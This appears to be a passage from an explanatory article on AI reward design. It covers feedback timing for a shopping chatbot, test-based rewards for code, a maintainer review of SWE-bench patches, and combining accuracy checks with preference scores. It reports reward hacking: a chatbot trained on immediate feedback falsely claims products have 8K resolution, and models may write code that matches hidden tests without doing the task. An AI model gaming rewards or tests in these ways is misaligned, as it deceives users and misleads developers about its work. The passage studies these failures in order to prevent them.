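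One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two did, while the one trained on later feedback said that none did. The researchers also report that later feedback improved both satisfaction and true value in a study with people. After training only on the shop, the later-feedback chatbot did better than the immediate-feedback one on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

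The researchers simulated the outcomes in training from a table of product features, so the reward is based on a world they designed. Real outcomes take longer and are harder to trace to one answer. A model may also exploit whatever the later feedback leaves out. For example, if a customer learns only that the television works, the chatbot isn't rewarded for mentioning a cheaper one.

### Running the code

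Code is easier to check than advice because a computer can run it. The usual verifiable reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 if it fails any. Each test gives the program an input and compares its output with the expected output. Developers hide some or all of the tests because a model that could read them might write a program that returns the expected outputs without doing the task.

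For the sales script, one test could supply twelve files with a damaged row and require an error message that identifies that row. The script with the neat table would fail, and the one with the ugly error message would pass.

More tests help only if they cover the right cases. If a bug affects 1% of inputs and developers choose test inputs at random, the program passes 20 tests with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and 300 tests with probability 5%. But if only damaged rows trigger the bug and no test contains one, even 300 tests can't detect it. Hiding the tests from the model doesn't solve this, because training still rewards incorrect programs that pass them, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment with two easy tests.

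A March 2026 study compared tests with expert judgment. Four maintainers of three open-source projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). The patches addressed real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to decide whether a patch works, and 265 of them had passed those tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

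The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Because such decisions vary this much, the researchers divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The experts caught functional errors that the tests had missed: some patches did not fix the reported problem, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. They rejected other patches for poor code quality, such as wordiness or disregard for the project's standards. Code quality is partly a matter of polish, but it matters to the people who maintain the code.

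Failing the tests was much stronger evidence that a patch was bad than passing them was that it was good. The maintainers also reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a good patch for only one problem.

The five models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current models may do better. Each had one attempt, without the chance human programmers usually get to respond to a reviewer. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The result shows that passing these tests was a poor substitute for the maintainers' approval, but the models may still have been able to write acceptable patches.

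### How cheaply developers can check the world

Running a program usually takes little time and no human effort, and the result does not depend on how tidy the code looks. Writing good tests takes more work, but developers can reuse them for every attempt. Fidelity is therefore easier to reward in code than in images or text, at least for behaviour that the tests cover.

Text varies more in how hard it is to check. Comparing a short answer with a key takes almost no effort. Long answers are harder, and the original VeriScore needed about two minutes for each. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds, but the checker occupied 32 high-end graphics processors while training used another 40. They cite an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues process answers two to four times as fast by looking for contradictions in the whole answer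 at once. Neither method helps when no reliable source exists, and the outcome of advice may take months to appear.

A detector can easily estimate whether an image looks like a photograph, but not whether it accurately shows a particular kitchen or bridge. Checking that requires a record of the place, so someone would have to go there with a camera. When developers already have a reference photograph, as when a program restores a picture they blurred on purpose, they can measure distortion directly.

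### Combining a check with a preference score

Fidelity checks give many acceptable outputs the same score. A refusal and a useful answer may both contain no errors, and a clear program and a tangled one may both pass every test. Raters can choose the better output in each pair, and the maintainers' reviews suggest that good raters also notice faults that the check missed. Checks also catch errors that raters overlook, such as a false date in a confidently written paragraph.

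The strongest evidence for combining fidelity and preference rewards in text comes from an experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Training on accuracy had reduced usefulness, and adding a judge restored it. For images, Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained generators first on the discriminator and then on ImageReward. For a similar shift in brightness, saturation or contrast, these generators reached higher HPSv2 scores than those trained on ImageReward alone. Preference training was no longer needed to correct malformed animals, so it could improve appeal with less distortion of colour.

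When the two scores are added together, a more polished answer can earn a higher reward despite containing more errors. In the reward that combined accuracy with the judge, winning the judge's comparison added 0.1. In an answer with ten claims, changing one from supported to unsupported subtracts 1/11, or 0.09, so a model gains slightly if one unsupported claim is enough to win the comparison. In an answer with twenty claims, it would still gain slightly with two. The small weight on the judge limits the damage, but a judge that favours confident wording would still push the model towards less accurate answers.

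A developer can prevent this trade by counting the preference score only when an output passes the check. The veto for cartoons that came out too photographic worked this way, and it did better than a bonus for passing. Under this rule, an answer giving the false date for the bridge would get no credit for its prose, while a clear account of the conflicting records would score higher than a bare "I don't know". But the rule depends heavily on the accuracy of the check, because a good answer would be rejected if the check wrongly found a contradiction, and the polish of a false answer would count in full if the check missed the error.

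For code, the order also saves money, because tests can discard most broken patches before a maintainer spends time on them. The maintainer's choices among the rest can then supply the preference score. A maintainer understands the project and will have to maintain the result, and so has more reason than a crowdworker to look beyond how tidy a patch looks.
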